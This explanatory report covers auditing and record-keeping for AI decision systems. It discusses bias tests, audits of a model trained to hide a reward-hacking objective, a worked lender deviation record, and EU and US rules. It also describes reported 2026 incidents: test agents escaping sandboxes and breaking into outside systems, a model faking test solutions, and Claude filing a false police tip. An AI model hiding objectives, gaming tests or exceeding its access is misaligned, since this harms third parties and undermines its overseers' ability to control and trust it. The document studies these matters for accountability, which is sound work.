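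Artificial cases can also be too simple. In Karvonen and Marks's basic test, which included instructions not to discriminate, Mistral Small 24B had a racial gap of about 2 per cent in interview rates. When they added Meta's name, location and culture to the prompt, the gap rose to 11 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed a similar gap in three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. An auditor therefore needs to test with the full prompt that the deployed system uses.

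The most direct check is to repeat the test on real cases. When Castleman and colleagues switched to anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average, but the ranking of the models stayed about the same. An auditor can also use weights from a factorial experiment to predict the system's past decisions on real applicants. If the predictions are poor, the system probably applies a criterion or combination of criteria that the experiment left out.

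### Anthropic's blind audit

All these methods start with a suspicion about a particular factor or instruction. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward signals that developers use in training, and then to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective.

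The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but with only one team given restricted access, the difference could also reflect skill or luck. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with an AI agent in place of human teams. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. The tool used a second model to write many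 fragments of text for the target model to continue, and required no access to the target's internal activity.

Tools for inspecting that internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools. This is consistent with the result of the human audit, because the agent never had the training data and often failed to make good use of what its tools found. In one case, a tool pointed to programming competitions, but the agent did not realise that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

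Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model to hide its behaviour. Against the most resistant group, the agent's success rate averaged only 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An audit of this kind that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden criterion, particularly if its training may have taught it to conceal one.

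## Recording the gap: baselines, change logs and incident reports

An audit shows how a system behaves on the day of the test. A judge or regulator usually wants to know what it did to a particular person on an earlier date, and whether anyone had agreed to that. By the time they ask, the organisation may have replaced the model and lost the staff who ran it, so the answer depends on records from the time.

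Suppose a lender refuses a loan on 12 March and the applicant challenges the refusal in November. An investigator starts with the lender's log entry for the decision, which lists the model's version number, the inputs, a predicted risk of 8.6 per cent and a cut-off of 8 per cent. The investigator loads the saved March version, enters the same inputs and gets 8.6 per cent again, so the saved version and inputs are probably the right ones. The investigator then compares the inputs, rules and cut-off with the ones the credit committee approved, and checks the change log for anything that explains a difference.

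Each of the records in the table, which largely match the evidence that J.S. Held expects courts to want, answers a different question.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved purpose and criteria, dated and signed | What the system should have done | Nobody can show that the decision was a departure |
| Baseline results | How the approved version behaved | A fault present from the start looks the same as a new one |
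| Saved versions of the model, prompt, rules and settings | What produced the decision | The investigator can test only today's system |
| Input data as the model received them | Whether the data were wrong | A broken feed looks like a bad model |
| Change log with date, author, reviewer and reason | Who changed what, and who agreed | A deliberate change looks like an accident |
| Decision log | Which version handled which person | The lender can't find the people affected |
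| Overrides and complaints | What staff did with the output, and what they heard about it | An employee's decision looks like the model's |

A language model needs a fuller log, because it may give a different answer when an investigator runs it again. The operator has to store the answer, the full prompt, any documents or tools the model used, and the settings. An operator that rents a model can't save its weights, and the model's name may not identify a version. For example, the model behind "gpt-5-chat-latest" appears to have changed while the name stayed the same. For rented models, dated results from a regression set are therefore the best evidence of how the model behaved in a given month.

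The log should also be hard to alter unnoticed. One method is to store in each entry a *hash* of the previous entry, a short code computed from its text. If someone later edits an entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This can reveal tampering, but it can't show that the original entry was true.

### A deviation record for a wrong cut-off

In an invented example, a lender's committee has approved a rule to refuse anyone with a predicted risk above 8 per cent. In September 2026 an analyst notices that the lender has accepted only 56 per cent of applicants since June, down from its usual 60 per cent. The monitoring software raised no alarm because it tracks the population stability index of the inputs and scores, and neither has changed. The analyst opens the live settings and finds the cut-off set at 7 per cent.

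The lender saves a copy of those settings before anyone corrects them, then opens a deviation record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended value | Refuse above 8 per cent predicted risk (committee minutes, 14 January 2026) |
| Observed value | Refuse above 7 per cent (copy of live settings, 15 September 2026) |
| Evidence | The decision log shows automatic approvals between 7 and 8 per cent until 2 June, and none from 3 June |
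| Start date | 3 June 2026, when a software release went live |
| People affected | 477 of 12,000 applicants |
| Cause | An engineer included a settings file left over from a test. The reviewer read the release note, which mentioned only faster loading, and did not check the settings |
| Decision | The credit committee restores 8 per cent (17 September) |
| Remedy | Write to all 477, correct the reasons given for refusal, offer a new decision and compensate anyone who paid more elsewhere |
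| Closing test | Replay all 12,000 applications, check the next 2,000, and test the new alarm |

The lender finds 540 applicants with a predicted risk between 7 and 8 per cent. Of these, 41 broke another approved rule and would have failed anyway, and staff overruled the system to lend to another 22. That leaves 540 − 41 − 22 = 477 people affected, or 4 per cent of all applicants, which matches the fall in the acceptance rate.

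Without logged scores, the lender could still estimate from that fall that it had wrongly refused about 480 people. To identify them, it would have to rescore all the applications using the saved model and inputs. If it had kept neither, it could not identify any of them. If the committee had never written down its cut-off, the lender could not show that 7 per cent was wrong.

The committee might decide that 7 per cent is the better cut-off, perhaps because the economy is weakening. It could approve 7 per cent from 17 September onwards, but that approval would not cover the refusals since June, and the 477 people would still need a remedy. Someone who borrowed £10,000 elsewhere for a year at 14 per cent instead of 11, and repaid it at the end, paid £300 too much in interest.

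After restoring the setting, the lender runs two checks before closing the record. It first replays the 12,000 applications, and every automatic decision must match that of the approved version. It then checks the acceptance rate for the next 2,000 applicants. Chance would typically move that rate by about 1.1 percentage points, so a rate still near 56 per cent would stand out. The lender has also added a daily comparison between the live and approved settings. To test it, an engineer puts a wrong cut-off into a copy of the system and checks that the alarm goes off.

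### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires detailed records for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people for credit. The *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must write technical documentation of the design and tests, keep it for ten years, and build in automatic logging. The provider and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs kept for the minimum period would have covered the invented lender's mistake, but they could have been deleted before a lawsuit a year later.

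These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit assessment, as National Law Review notes, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender may therefore need its change log to determine whether the Act covers its model.

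Providers must also have a plan for monitoring a system after its release, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

The European Commission gave August 2026 as the start date for the duty to report serious incidents, and the amendment did not move it. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so the duty seems to have little practical effect before then. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty's aims as early warning and clear accountability. According to the law firm Jones Walker, providers will have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the type of incident. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that a deployer that can't reach the provider within 24 hours must report the incident itself.

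Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The lender's 477 refusals would probably qualify only if they amounted to unlawful discrimination. A lender that recorded only reportable incidents would have no record of the refusals.

American bank regulators ask for less. In guidance issued in 2011, they asked for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and where it might fail. The Federal Reserve's 2026 replacement has two sentences on documentation, about how it can help a bank keep operating, track recommendations and exceptions, and fix problems. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act are binding, and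 they generally require lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information used to judge them, for 25 months.

A medical device manufacturer can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes to the device before they are made. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration also asks the manufacturer to assess each change's likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. If a plan allows retraining only as long as the device still detects 90 per cent of tumours, for example, it does not cover a retrained version that detects 89 per cent. The manufacturer therefore needs a dated test result for every update.

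California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest must publish a safety framework and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, an incident qualifies mainly when the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

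### When OpenAI and Anthropic learned what their agents had done

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Meta made a similar disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of these incidents involved a deployed product, but each company had to reconstruct what its models had done, when it had found out and whom it had told.

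| Events | When they happened | When the company found them | When it told those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | July 2026, with earlier signs from May | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

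The date OpenAI "knew" depends on which of its staff are counted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the faults they could see, and the tests resumed. About seven weeks passed between the first observation and the alert of 19 July.

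A deviation record opened in May might have shortened that delay. It would have stated that the agents were supposed to work alone and offline and that staff had seen them do otherwise, and the team handling the July outage could have found it. But the record would have helped only if someone was required to read it before restarting the tests. The July repair also wiped the agents' messages from the live system. OpenAI could still date the first message to 12 May, so other evidence must have survived.

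OpenAI's public account grew in stages. By the end of July, it had disclosed that the models reached more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published their own investigation the same day. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

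Anthropic moved faster once it began its review on 23 July, publishing six days after it found the first three incidents (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). But the earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

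Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission while preparing material for METR, and found the fourth incident in the omitted set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's values, because the prompt had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. In September it also identified two recurring problems in the models themselves. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes willing to do harm to complete a task. Incident reports therefore need version numbers as much as models do, so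 that readers can see which conclusions the company has revised and why.

A smaller case shows how a vague task makes intended behaviour harder to record. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Nobody wanted a false tip, but such a task could easily lead a model to fill in a form. To complete the record's "intended value" field, Anthropic would need the exact instructions, including anything they said about submitting forms.

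Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. Judging that criticism also requires the date when Anthropic's staff first found the tip.

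Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the events into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data. It leaves out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and that it notified each government agency involved. Outsiders can't check these claims as easily without the names, though the Philadelphia police confirmed the main facts of the case there.

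Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, has asked Anthropic for the rules it uses to decide when staff must tell leaders, affected parties and the government about an incident. The follow-up letter from his office cites OpenAI's failure to escalate what its team saw in May.

In November 2026 four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know their systems don't consistently act as intended and have no reliable way to control them, and it seeks a court order against the companies. No court has ruled on these allegations. The allegation that OpenAI discovered the July intrusion only days after it happened fits OpenAI's own dates. The complaint also lists the Philadelphia tip among "autonomous cyberattacks and similar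 'loss of control' events", which makes a form that a spam filter caught sound similar to a break-in. A published severity scale would make such comparisons easier to judge.

### What record-keeping costs

Good records contain a lot of personal data. A lender's decision log includes people's incomes and debts, and a chatbot's log may include things its users have told nobody else. These logs can help an applicant prove a mistake, but they also expose that applicant if someone steals them. The lender can replace names with codes, store the key that links them separately, and delete entries once the time limit for claims has passed, but it must stop deleting when a dispute begins.

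The data that would reveal discrimination are often the most sensitive. The Dutch tax authority broke the law partly by keeping records of citizens' second nationalities for too long. The EU's July amendment allows more organisations, including deployers, to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

Storing records costs a lender little. At 10 kilobytes each, the 12,000 decisions in the example take up 120 megabytes. Reading the records of AI agents takes much more work. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the July attack, most of which achieved nothing. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, simple checks picked out 9.2 million for closer review. A full-time employee reading one per minute would need about 90 years to finish. Anthropic used Claude instead, which made the search possible,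 but the search could miss anything Claude fails to notice about its own behaviour.

Written admissions can also be used against a company in court. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because liability often depends on whether a company could foresee a danger and knew about it. The November complaint supports their point, since it quotes the defendants' executives and a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour. They also say the companies will probably argue in their defence that they warned people often and worked to reduce the harm.

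The invented lender would gain little protection by not writing a deviation record. The decision log would still contain the wrong cut-off, and the lender would have no evidence that it had acted promptly. American federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, though they may admit evidence of it for other purposes. The lender can keep its lawyers' advice in a separate, confidential document, but it can't make the facts confidential by putting them there too.

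Paperwork can give a false impression of control, and this drawback is the hardest to notice. The lender's June release had a change log entry, a release note and a reviewer's approval, but the wrong cut-off still went live. Two Sigma's change tickets had a similar weakness. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed.

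A lender can check its change log for signs of weak review. Suppose a reviewer has approved 400 changes in a row. If 1 in 100 changes contained a fault and the reviewer caught every one, the chance of no rejections would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. Either the changes were unusually good or the reviewer was missing faults. To test this, the lender can add a few harmless but faulty changes to the queue and count how many the reviewer rejects. One might set the cut-off to 7 per cent, for example, while its note mentions only faster loading.
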